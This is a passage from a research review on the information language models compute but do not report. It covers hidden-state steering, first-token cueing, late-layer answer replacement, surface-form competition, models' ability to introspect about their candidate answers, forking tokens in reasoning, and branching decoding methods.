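Ruscio and Thompson next tested what would happen if the right token had as much support as right answers usually get. They measured how far the last hidden state extends along the right token's column of the output matrix when a model answers correctly, and took the median. For each failure, they pushed the hidden state along the right token's column until it reached this median, and let the model write the rest of the answer.

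| Result after the push | Eight main models (1B–8B) | Five Qwen3 models (0.6B–14B) |
|---|---|---|
| Right first token | 82.7–92.5% | 46.8–85.4% |
| Right full answer | 30.5–38.0% | 20.7–37.1% |

Much of the gap between the rows arises because a first token such as “San” doesn't settle the answer.

The first-token figures are weak evidence about what information the models contain. The push uses the right answer, and a large enough push would make almost any token win. A random push of the same size recovered the right token in less than 1% of failures, but it wasn't aimed at any candidate, so pushing a decoy to the same level would be a better control. Among failures with similar starting margins, the push also recovered the right token 7 to 16 points less often when that token had been readable than when it hadn't. This was true in all eight main models, although in three of them the difference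 could be due to chance.

When Ruscio and Thompson set the rival's support to the level of a typical runner-up in successful answers, the right token won in only 2.6% to 7.6% of failures. This suggests that in most failures the right token is weak and would lose to other candidates too, rather than narrowly losing to an unusually strong rival.

A push can also fail because it raises similar tokens. In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, pushing along Canberra's column raises the logit of "Sydney" by 0.9 for every 1.0 that "Canberra" gains. To close a gap of 0.7, the push would have to raise "Canberra" by almost 7. In nearly all the unsuccessful pushes, the original rival stayed ahead. Whether it does depends on this overlap, its starting logit and the level chosen for the right token. The rival stayed ahead in 7% to 16% of failures in the main models and in 51% for the smallest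 Qwen3 model.

Ruscio and Thompson tested an edit that didn't have the right answer built into it. They searched for questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, and found 18 to 45 pairs per main model. They then copied the hidden state at the last position, three quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful run into the failing one. The right token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, versus 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. For these questions, much of the difference between success and failure must arise before the last quarter of the layers.

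They also tested whether the readable evidence affects the output. In readable failures, they removed the right token's direction from the middle layer where the logit lens detected it most strongly. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.8 logits across the 13 models, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But some of this fall is automatic, because layers add to the residual stream, so anything removed in the middle stays missing unless a later layer replaces it.

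### Supplying the first token

A simpler way to make a model start correctly is to write the first token of its reply for it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) call this First-Token Cueing in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a different study with the same main title. The method's name refers to people who can't produce a word they know until someone gives them its first sound.

The researchers tested 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Their main English results come from three sets of factual questions and include only answers of at least two tokens, because in a one-token answer the cue would be the whole answer. Another model graded the replies, and its grades matched labels the researchers had checked for 93% of a sample.

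The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It also broke some answers that had been right, especially in the smallest models:

| Model | Errors corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44.5% | 4.8% |

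Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a nearly constant share of errors in models with about 1 billion parameters or more. That share was between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models. Cueing also raised every model's accuracy in all seven languages of a separate test.

The cue worked best when the model had already ranked the right token close to the top. Averaged over the 16 models, the results were:

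| Rank of the right first token without the cue | Corrected by the cue | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Second to fifth | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6th to 50th | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51st to 1,000th | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Below 1,000th | 30.3% | 13.6% |

In the first row, the model had already chosen the right token, so the cue changed nothing. The 5.5% is probably noise from running and grading the model twice.

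The table also gives a stricter count than Hits@k with three-letter matches, because it requires the exact token. The right token was among the top five in 29% of errors and among the top 50 in 59%. But a fifth to a third of the right answers began with a single-character token, which many wrong answers would share.

#### How much does the cue give away?

A model that hasn't learned which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might still answer "Paris" if given the first letter, "P". A cue reveals more when the token it supplies was less probable. Supplying a token that had a probability of 0.1% conveys about 10 bits, enough to pick one out of a thousand equally likely answers. According to the table, the right token ranked below fifth in roughly two thirds of the corrected errors, so there is a serious concern that the cue gave away the answer.

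Sok and colleagues replaced the cue with a random token, and accuracy fell for every model, by 23 points on average. With two Llama models, they also tried the most probable wrong token, and accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points. A general opening, “Given the question, my answer is:”, made almost no difference. The gain therefore doesn't come just from filling in the start of the reply. But a wrong first token usually rules out the right answer, so these tests can't separate the effect of the model's knowledge from that of the hint.

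The crossed-cue control is better suited to that. It pairs questions of the same type, such as two about Olympic host cities whose answers are Paris and London, and gives each model both “P” and “L” as starts for the answer to each question. Each token is right for one question and wrong for the other, which cancels out any effect of the token itself. The researchers used only questions where the right token was outside the model's leading candidates, and compared starts whose probabilities differed by a factor of at most 2.7.

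Both cues changed the model's answer about equally often, so a changed answer is no evidence of knowledge. The difference was in how confidently the models continued:

| Model | Right start continued more confidently | Accuracy with no cue | Accuracy with the more confident start | Accuracy with the right cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
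| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

If only the hint mattered, the second column would be near 50%. A wrong cue almost never led to a right answer, so choosing between the two starts at random would give about half the accuracy in the last column, or 15% for Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing by confidence gave 25.3%.

The models therefore have some information about the right start, but not on most of these questions. If they recognised it on some questions and had no preference on the rest, the second column would correspond to recognising it on 20% to 33% of all these questions. Under the same conditions, the cue corrected about 40% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, so the hint alone probably explains some of the corrections. The gain was also larger when the first token had more characters, which fits that explanation.

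Written reasoning corrected many of the same errors without the cue. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, at least one attempt was right for 59% of the questions it had originally answered wrong. The cue corrected the model's answers to 60% of those questions and 27% of the other questions it had missed. Some of the correct attempts may have been lucky guesses, but the overlap suggests that the cue often helps with facts the model has stored.

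A model can still continue a wrong start more confidently than the right one, even when it continues the right one more confidently than most alternatives. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B complete an answer starting with each of 36 letters and digits. The set contained a right answer for 64.2% of questions, but choosing the most probable answer was only 52.2% accurate, compared with 50.0% for greedy decoding. When the model's own first character was wrong, it continued the right one more confidently than the median alternative in 83% of cases, but more confidently than its own wrong choice in only 40%.

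### Do late layers replace a right answer?

A right answer might also rank first in the middle layers and then fall behind in later ones. The best-known evidence comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested 11 older models on classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In one version, the labels in the examples were all wrong in a consistent way, such as "sport" for every vegetable. The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's answer at each layer.

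With true and false examples, accuracy was similar in the early layers and then diverged sharply. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every task. After that point, false examples made the answers worse. Switching off the late layers therefore raised accuracy on prompts with false labels:

| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers off | True labels, full model | True labels, late layers off |
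|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The gain is large only for GPT-J; for GPT-NeoX it is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. In GPT-J, most of the effect came from attention heads, which look up information in the earlier text. Switching off only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off only the late multi-layer perceptrons raised it to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that copy labels from similar examples. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the gap between false and true examples on average.

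If a prompt labels 40 vegetables “sport”, it is debatable whether “sport” is a wrong answer for the next one, since it fits the pattern. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) compared false labels with sums in which every example's result was one too high. It argues that in both cases models work in two steps and base the second on the result of the first. On that account, the correct answer in the middle layers is an intermediate result that the model needs in order to follow the pattern.

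Later tests had mixed results. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined prompts that push a model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the signal for the correct answer peaked before the last layer and then weakened, as Halawi and colleagues would predict. In Llama 3.1 70B, the signal was strongest at the last layer.

*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) found that in models that accept images, late layers can shift an answer from one based on the picture to one based on the accompanying text. But answers also shift late when the model ends up right, so stopping at an earlier layer would lose some correct answers. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which middle layers briefly rank a wrong answer above the right one and late layers correct it. When the researchers weakened the late layers, up to 29% of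 the answers in which the wrong option had a strong early lead changed, compared with 3% of the others.

Other errors appear to form early. In an audio model, *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that 85% of 73 wrong answers had formed before the output layer, and 59% by a fifth of the way through the model. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B passages that contradicted what it had memorised. They used probes to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory, and the probes' accuracy rose until layer 16 of 32. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier work in which right and wrong predictions had similar confidence curves across layers, so a drop in confidence would not reliably identify an error.

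Late replacement therefore does happen, mostly when something in the prompt steers the model towards a wrong answer. There is much weaker evidence that it causes ordinary factual errors, where the prompt contains only the question.

### One answer, several wordings

A right answer can also lose because its probability is divided among several ways of writing it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice questions where the model's answer is taken to be the option with the most probable text. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is “whirlpool bath”. A model may give most of its probability to “bathtub”, which isn't an option, and so rank “puddle” above “whirlpool bath”.

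Their remedy divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as “the answer is:”. In logarithms, this subtracts a baseline for each answer, much like the split of the selection margin. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier half of the ARC science exam. The remedy corrects for any reason an option is improbable in general, so it's unclear how much of the gains came from correcting for competing wordings.

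*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competing wordings can't change which option should win if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if the top two options have 50% and 30% and unlisted wordings have 15%, adding all 15% to the second option would only bring it to 45%.

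In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) took open questions and added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one case, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the model split 49% of the probability among three such tokens: “Saint” (24.4%), “C” (13.1%) and “St” (11.5%). Greedy decoding chose “Mos” because it was the most likely single token, at 31.2%.

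They then counted the errors where the right answer's first tokens had a total probability of at least 20%. The share rose with model size, but in most of these cases the model had started with a right token and continued wrongly:

| Model | Errors with at least 20% on right first tokens | Errors where the model also chose a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 6.0% |
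| Qwen2.5 72B | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 10.2% |

Only the last column can include cases like Saint Basil's, so at this threshold a split between first tokens explains at most 3% to 10% of errors. For the largest models the true share is probably lower. When Qwen2.5 72B made such an error, the wrong token had an average probability of 57%. That leaves at most 43% for the right answer, so combining all its wordings would typically not be enough to win. Yeom and colleagues also found that splitting was most pronounced in small models and in base models.

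The middle column is less informative than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, a model should answer "Adam Smith" but writes "Adam Levine". The probability of "Adam" counts as support for "Adam Smith", though all of it may have come from "Adam Levine".

Some of the errors may also be correct replies that were marked wrong. Yeom and colleagues marked a reply as wrong unless it contained an accepted form of the answer, and Llama 3.1 70B got 44.7% right on questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. In the cueing study, which used a language model to judge replies, Llama 3.1 70B got 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. The prompts and samples differed, and Yeom and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model, but string matching probably rejected many correct replies. A correct reply worded differently from the accepted answers often begins with the same token as one of them, so it would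 count as an error with high support for the right answer.

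## Can a model say what its other candidates were?

Most users can't see a model's logits or hidden states, but they can ask it what else it might have answered. If its replies were reliable, users could learn much of the unreported information without a probe or a lens.

A model can give three kinds of report about its candidates. In the invented example about Australia's capital, the probabilities were 69.6% for “Canberra”, 25.6% for “Sydney” and 3.5% for “Melbourne”. The model could name the alternatives (“it might also be Sydney or Melbourne”), give their relative probabilities (“about 70% Canberra and 26% Sydney”) or state one confidence figure (“I'm 70% sure”). The confidence figure gives the least information, because it doesn't show that most of the remaining 30% is on “Sydney”.

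A model's list of its other candidates may be accurate without being based on its own scores. It could mention “Sydney” and “Melbourne” because they are Australia's largest cities, whatever probabilities it had given them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard than accuracy. The model must have some internal recognition of its own state before describing it. A description that the model could have inferred from its earlier output doesn't count.

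### Asking for every answer at once

In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested models on number sequences with more than one valid continuation. The next number after 7, 11, 15 is 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, but 15 if the rule combines 3x and 3 with a bitwise "or", an operation on their binary digits. The prompt listed the permitted types of rule, so a model could in principle work out every valid answer. The main models were OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, all long superseded.

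Probabilities were available only for text-davinci-003, and only for its top five tokens. The model almost always ranked valid alternatives above wrong ones when it had to give the next number, but did so at most 30% of the time when it had to pick the rule from a list. Bartsch and colleagues conclude that models compute several answers internally and give the alternatives "non-trivial" probability. That description is generous, since the median log-probability of a valid number that the model didn't choose was about −13.8, or one in a million. This was still clearly higher than the median for a wrong number, which was −20.7, or one in a billion.

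The researchers then asked the models for all possible answers, up to five. Most of the answers the models gave were valid, but they left out many others. Their recall, the share of valid answers they named, was at most 0.41 for the next number and 0.49 for the rule. Recall rose as the prompt included more worked examples, up to ten, the most that would fit.

Recall was measured against every valid answer, including any that a model never computed, so low recall doesn't show that the models failed to report their own candidates. The results for rules also suggest that the models' lists didn't simply reflect their scores. The scores from text-davinci-003 seldom favoured valid alternative rules, but it had the highest recall for rules of the three models. However, it picked from options in one test and wrote the rules itself in the other.

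Asking a model for all its candidates at once may also miss some that are available. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People who tried to report all twelve letters named only four or five. In other trials, a tone played after the letters disappeared indicated which row to report, and people named about three of its four letters. They couldn't predict the row, so about nine of the twelve letters must have been available just after the flash. In a similar test for language models, researchers would ask for one candidate per run, such as the second choice or the one beginning with “S”, and compare the total with the number the model names when asked for all of them. The question shouldn't contain the candidate, because the model could then evaluate it from scratch.

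### A summary that predicts the next answer

A better standard for a model's report is the set of answers that the same model actually gives. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, sampled many answers to each question and tested how well a short summary conveyed them. An ideal summary S contains as much information about the model's next answer B as the N sampled answers do:

I(S; B) = I(A₁, …, A_N; B).

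To approximate this, they sample a new answer, blank out one word and have a second model, the judge, predict the missing word twice, first given the summary and then given 50 sampled answers. The score, where lower is better, is the distance between the two predictions, averaged over the words of 50 new answers per question and 1,000 questions per dataset.

One of the paper's examples asks for Australia's first prime minister, who was Edmund Barton. The judge has to fill in the surname after “Edmund”. It gives “Barton” 70% and “Deakin” 28% when it sees the summary, compared with 78% and 18% when it sees the samples. The summary therefore makes “Deakin” look ten percentage points too likely, and the score penalises the summary for this.

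The researchers checked the score on summaries of known quality. A good summary scored better than one with altered facts in 98.8% of cases, and better than an accurate one that left out some possibilities or details in 93.2%. The score also agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.69 compared with 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

They then tested 20 open models on three sets of factual questions. One prompt asked for a summary of all possible answers, and another asked the model to reason about the possibilities first. In a third method, the software sampled 10 or 20 answers and gave them back to the same model to summarise. The baseline was the ordinary greedy answer with no alternatives at all. The table gives the scores of six models, multiplied by 1,000:

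| Model | Questions where all samples agreed | Greedy answer | Asked for a summary | Asked to reason first | Shown 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 96 | 99 | 101 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

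Only three of the 20 models improved with the direct prompts, by at most two points. With 20 samples, every model except Qwen2.5 0.5B beat its greedy answer. Four models trained to reason did no better without samples. Qwen3 8B, for example, scored 103 with its greedy answer, 104 after reasoning and 89 with 20 samples, where lower is better.

The scale has no natural unit, and even a careful summary scores far above zero, so the gains from samples, which seem small, are hard to judge. People's summaries of samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, compared with 88 for the model's own summaries of its samples on the same questions.

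The greedy answer is a demanding baseline. If all the samples agree, it is already the best possible summary, whereas a prompt that asks for all possibilities invites the model to list some that it would never give. This happened often. Kirchhof and colleagues compared the summaries that Qwen2.5 72B wrote after reasoning with its sampled answers:

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
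|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% of questions | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

Their figures show a weak connection between the number of options in the summary and whether the samples agree, though they conclude that the two are nearly independent. The summary gave one answer for 33% of the questions where the samples agreed (18 of 54) and 15% of those where the samples differed (7 of 46). The summary's main fault was listing too many options.

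Summaries that describe the model's own answers poorly can still give a user useful information about the world, because the extra options sometimes include the right answer. On one of the datasets, the right answer appeared in 71.3% of greedy answers, 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning and 76.0% of the summaries based on samples.

### Where the failure lies

Nearly all the models could write a good summary of the options and their frequencies once they had samples to read, so the problem must be obtaining the distribution without samples. The hidden states might contain the distribution in a form the model can't put into words, or the model might not have computed it.

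The second possibility is realistic for answers of several tokens. The hidden state at the end of the question directly gives probabilities for only the first token. The rest of each answer depends on calculations the model performs after choosing that token. Sampling 20 answers carries out those calculations 20 times, while a model that describes its candidate answers without sampling them would have to anticipate the results.

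Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries based on samples. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new questions from the same dataset, which suggests that it memorised particular summaries. If the distribution were easy to read from the hidden states, this training would probably have worked. But one failure with one model doesn't show that the information is absent.

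Users can practically get around the problem by having the model summarise samples of its own answers, which takes about three times as long to generate as a greedy answer. This doesn't meet the stricter definition of introspection, because the model is reading its own output. Summarising samples also misses rare candidates. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 64% chance of appearing among 20 samples (1 − 0.95²⁰). Summarising would almost certainly miss the right answers that never came up in 1,000 samples in the hidden-knowledge study.

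### Does a model have special access to its own probabilities?

A report on just two candidates should be easier. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared what 21 open models answered about pairs of sentences with the probabilities they gave those sentences. The direct measure of a model's preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

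where S₁ and S₂ differ in one feature that makes only one of them grammatical. For the prompted measure, the researchers used questions such as “Which sentence is a better English sentence?” and compared the probabilities of the replies “1” and “2”, averaged over both orders. The approach builds on work by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who argued in 2023 that prompting is no substitute for measuring probabilities.

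Any two competent models tend to prefer grammatical sentences, so a match between the two measures wouldn't be enough to show self-knowledge. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's replies with the probabilities of other models too, including close relatives such as copies of the same OLMo model trained from different random starting points. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its replies should predict those probabilities better than they predict the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

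The replies showed no such advantage. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures was never above 0.25. The models did well on the grammar test by both methods, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions. In a second experiment, the question was which of two words better continued a text. Some texts were nonsense sentences or random sequences of words, so that finding the right answer couldn't explain any agreement between models. The result was the same, even among only the largest models.

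But the questions were about English, and a model could reasonably call an improbable sentence grammatical. The experiments show that models don't draw on their own probabilities in any special way when answering such questions. A model might still be able to report its probabilities if a prompt asked for them explicitly.

*Looking Inward* (2024) found more favourable evidence after training models to predict features of their own hypothetical replies, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own replies better than another model fine-tuned on the same facts about those replies did. Song and colleagues object that the two models may differ in other ways and that the comparison didn't control for their similarity.

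Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to a model's other candidate answers. *Looking Inward* suggests that a model may simulate its reply internally and then identify the requested feature in it. That would explain why self-prediction failed for some properties of longer replies, which a model probably can't simulate in one pass. But such a simulation would produce the model's first choice, and not necessarily any of the other candidates. The trained models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or follow-up question would influence their own answers.

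*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that training on answers alone can also produce correct self-predictions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its reply would be one of 50 arbitrary labels. Afterwards, it was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question not included in the training. The researchers allowed only the 50 labels as answers. They attribute the improvement to the model learning to associate a label with a prompt and giving the same label when asked about that prompt. This produces a correct self-report without the model inspecting its scores.

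Other tests do require access to internal states. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal states, and the model had to identify the position where they had inserted it. Success depended heavily on the concept:

| Model | Correct position, first set of concepts | Correct position, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 1.7% |
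| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7% | 18.3% |

The study labels the first set of concepts as open to introspection and the second as not, so the size of the gap may partly reflect how it sorted them. The high rates still show that models can report the location of some internal changes. But finding an artificial change is a different task from naming a candidate the model computed and rejected, so success at one may not carry over to the other.

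Van Duijn and colleagues review this research and call the evidence for special self-access mixed. They also describe experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases. Information can therefore affect an answer without appearing in the model's account of it.

### What remains after the model chooses a token

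To describe its alternatives after it has answered, a model needs some trace of them. The program running the model feeds back only the chosen token, not the scores. After “Canberra”, the new input token is the same whether “Sydney” had a probability of 25% or one in a million.

The earlier hidden states remain available, however. At each layer, attention can read the states that entered that layer at earlier positions. The last layer can therefore read the state from which the model computed its final ranking, but without the last layer's own contribution. Only the last layer's output is unavailable, including the exact final scores computed from it. The program usually keeps the information that attention needs in memory and can recompute it from the text if necessary.

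In a model with 32 layers, a later position can read a state produced by layer 28 only from layer 29 onwards, which leaves at most four layers to turn it into words. A candidate that appears in the middle layers leaves more layers for this. A candidate that appears in a late layer could therefore be hard to report even though it is still accessible. Testing this would require comparing reports of early and late candidates.

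Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for traces of continuations that a model didn't use. They compressed groups of hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared. In tasks with several correct continuations, the states before the output contained information about correct continuations that the model left out. The amount varied with task difficulty and model quality. The method describes averages over many prompts, so it can't list the alternatives for a particular question. It also doesn't show that the model used the shared information.

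### When one token decides the answer

When a model reasons in writing, it can lose an alternative long before it reaches the final answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for the tokens where this happens, which they call forking tokens. At each position in a text written by GPT-3.5, they tried every token among the top ten with a probability of at least 5%, had the model complete the text 30 times from each one, and recorded the final answers. Weighting these answers by their probabilities gives the outcome distribution, the chance of each final answer from that point on. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in this distribution.

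In one question, the model had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, it was almost certain to answer "Mia Sara", who was born on the same day in 1967. The model's estimated confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so an estimate from only the final tokens would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

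In a physics question, the model wrote an equation whose result was 8.9, the right answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. For the first digit, “9” had a probability of 54% and “8” had 29%. After writing “9”, the model continued reasoning from the wrong number. Some forks were less obvious. In a mathematics problem, the likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or “by”.

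Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 texts for each of seven tasks, because each text required about a million generated tokens:

| Task | Texts with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (AQuA) | 30% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
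| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |

The rates come from one older model. In most texts without a sudden change, the model favoured a single answer throughout, so a later report had little to leave out.

### Do hidden states track the road not taken?

Forking-path analysis finds alternatives by generating them, which doesn't show whether the model represents them as it writes. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.2 3B in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They trained a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution from the hidden state at each token, and a second probe to do the same from Gemma 2 2B's hidden states as it processed the same text. Any information in the words should be available to both models, but only Llama's states could reflect how Llama was likely to continue.

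At layer 8, the probe on Llama's states had an error of 0.11 and the probe on Gemma's states had an error of 0.19, where error measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of what the probes could predict was therefore already in the text, and a smaller part was specific to Llama's hidden states.

That smaller part is uncertain because the results come from ten mathematics questions, and Gemma may simply be the weaker reader of the two. The researchers also tested the probes on new tokens from the same texts used to train them. Neighbouring tokens often have nearly the same outcome distribution, so a probe can do well by recognising which part of a text a token comes from. Testing on new questions would remove this advantage.

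In another experiment, Zur and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by editing its hidden states. One question asked for the profit or loss on a book. The right answer was a 3% profit, but the model wrote that it would “calculate the loss” and ended with a 3% loss. Pushing the hidden states in a direction associated with the right answer often changed the outcome when done before the word “loss”, but almost never immediately after it. Across the tokens of this text, the push's success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would reach the right answer without the push.

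The push shows that hidden states can influence which path the model takes while another answer is still likely. The researchers never asked the model to describe that other answer, so the push doesn't show that it can.

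## Can the unreported information be put to use?

If a model's lower-ranked candidates contain information about the task, a method that uses them should beat one that uses only the reported answers. The gains so far have been modest. Choosing among 1,000 samples with a probe added 2.5 points over greedy decoding, and blocking “unsure” usually added a few points. Papers on other methods report much larger gains, but those can come from something other than the lower-ranked candidates. Some methods make the model write more before it answers, and others are trained on labelled examples that the ordinary model never had. A method can also benefit from the model's confidence in its first choice without using which candidates came second and third.

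### Branching over the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, worked mainly with models that had no training as assistants. Given a mathematics problem, such a model tends to write down an answer at once. The researchers took the ten highest-ranked first tokens, let the model continue greedily from each one, and kept the reply in which it was most confident of the final answer. They measured confidence as

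Δ = average of (p₁ − p₂) over the tokens of the answer,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two candidates at each position.

One problem is to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. With greedy decoding, which picks the top-ranked token at each step, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered “$60.00” with a confidence of 0.029. When it started from the tenth-ranked first token, “We”, it worked through the arithmetic and reached the right answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994.

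On GSM8K, the collection of grade-school problems, the results were:

| Method | Replies per question | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Most common answer among samples | 10 | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Branching, most confident reply | 10 | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Same prompt, most common answer | 10 | 39.4% | 85.3% |
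| Same prompt, branching, vote weighted by confidence | 10 | 48.4% | 87.0% |

Branching beat ordinary sampling by 12 and 23 points with the same number of replies, but its replies contained more reasoning. In a manual check of 100 questions, 88% of the most confident replies included written steps, which greedy replies often skipped. For PaLM-2 Large, one reply to a prompt that asked for reasoning did better than ten branches without the prompt. When both methods used the prompt, branching led by only 1.7 points, although Mistral-7B still gained 9 points from branching. Most of the original gain therefore seems to come from added computation, because an unusual first token leads the model to work the problem out, much as an instruction would.

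Probability was a poor guide to which of PaLM-2 Large's ten replies was correct. On the first 100 questions, choosing the most probable reply gave 37% accuracy, below the 44% of greedy decoding. Choosing the reply whose answer the model was most confident in gave 72%, because the alternatives often included a correct reply.

The sampling baseline is also at a disadvantage because it randomises every token, while branching randomises none after the first. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, found that a single sampled reply from Gemma-7B was right on 7.9% of GSM8K questions, compared with 11.6% for a greedy reply. They also re-tested branching and tested their own version of it, which starts from first tokens spaced increasingly far apart in the ranking (first, second, third, fifth, eighth and so on). If the model's confidence drops sharply early in a reply, their version goes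 back and tries other tokens at that point, so it can generate more than ten replies.

| Task and model | Greedy | Vote over 10 samples | Original branching | Version by Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 16.3% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 28.5% | 36.3% | 41.7% |
| MultiArith, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 46.9% | 72.3% | 74.3% |
| Sports sentences, Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
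| Sports sentences, Gemma-7B | 61.2% | 63.9% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| Sports sentences, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 54.6% | 51.0% | 58.0% |

The gains are large on arithmetic (the first three rows) and small or absent on two-choice sports questions, where written steps probably help less. This fits the explanation that branching works mainly by getting the model to reason.

Counting replies is a poor way to match computation, because the first token affects how long a reply becomes, and two sets of ten replies can differ severalfold in length. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three models trained to reason at length, whose reasoning usually begins with “Okay”, “Alright”, “First” or “To”. They took existing GSM8K solutions that began with “Okay” or “Alright”, replaced only that word with “To”, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. For the smallest model,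 the average length of the continuation fell from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. The small drop in accuracy also shows that a model that already reasons may gain little from reasoning longer, so the benefits of branching for older models may not carry over.

### Exploring other openings during training

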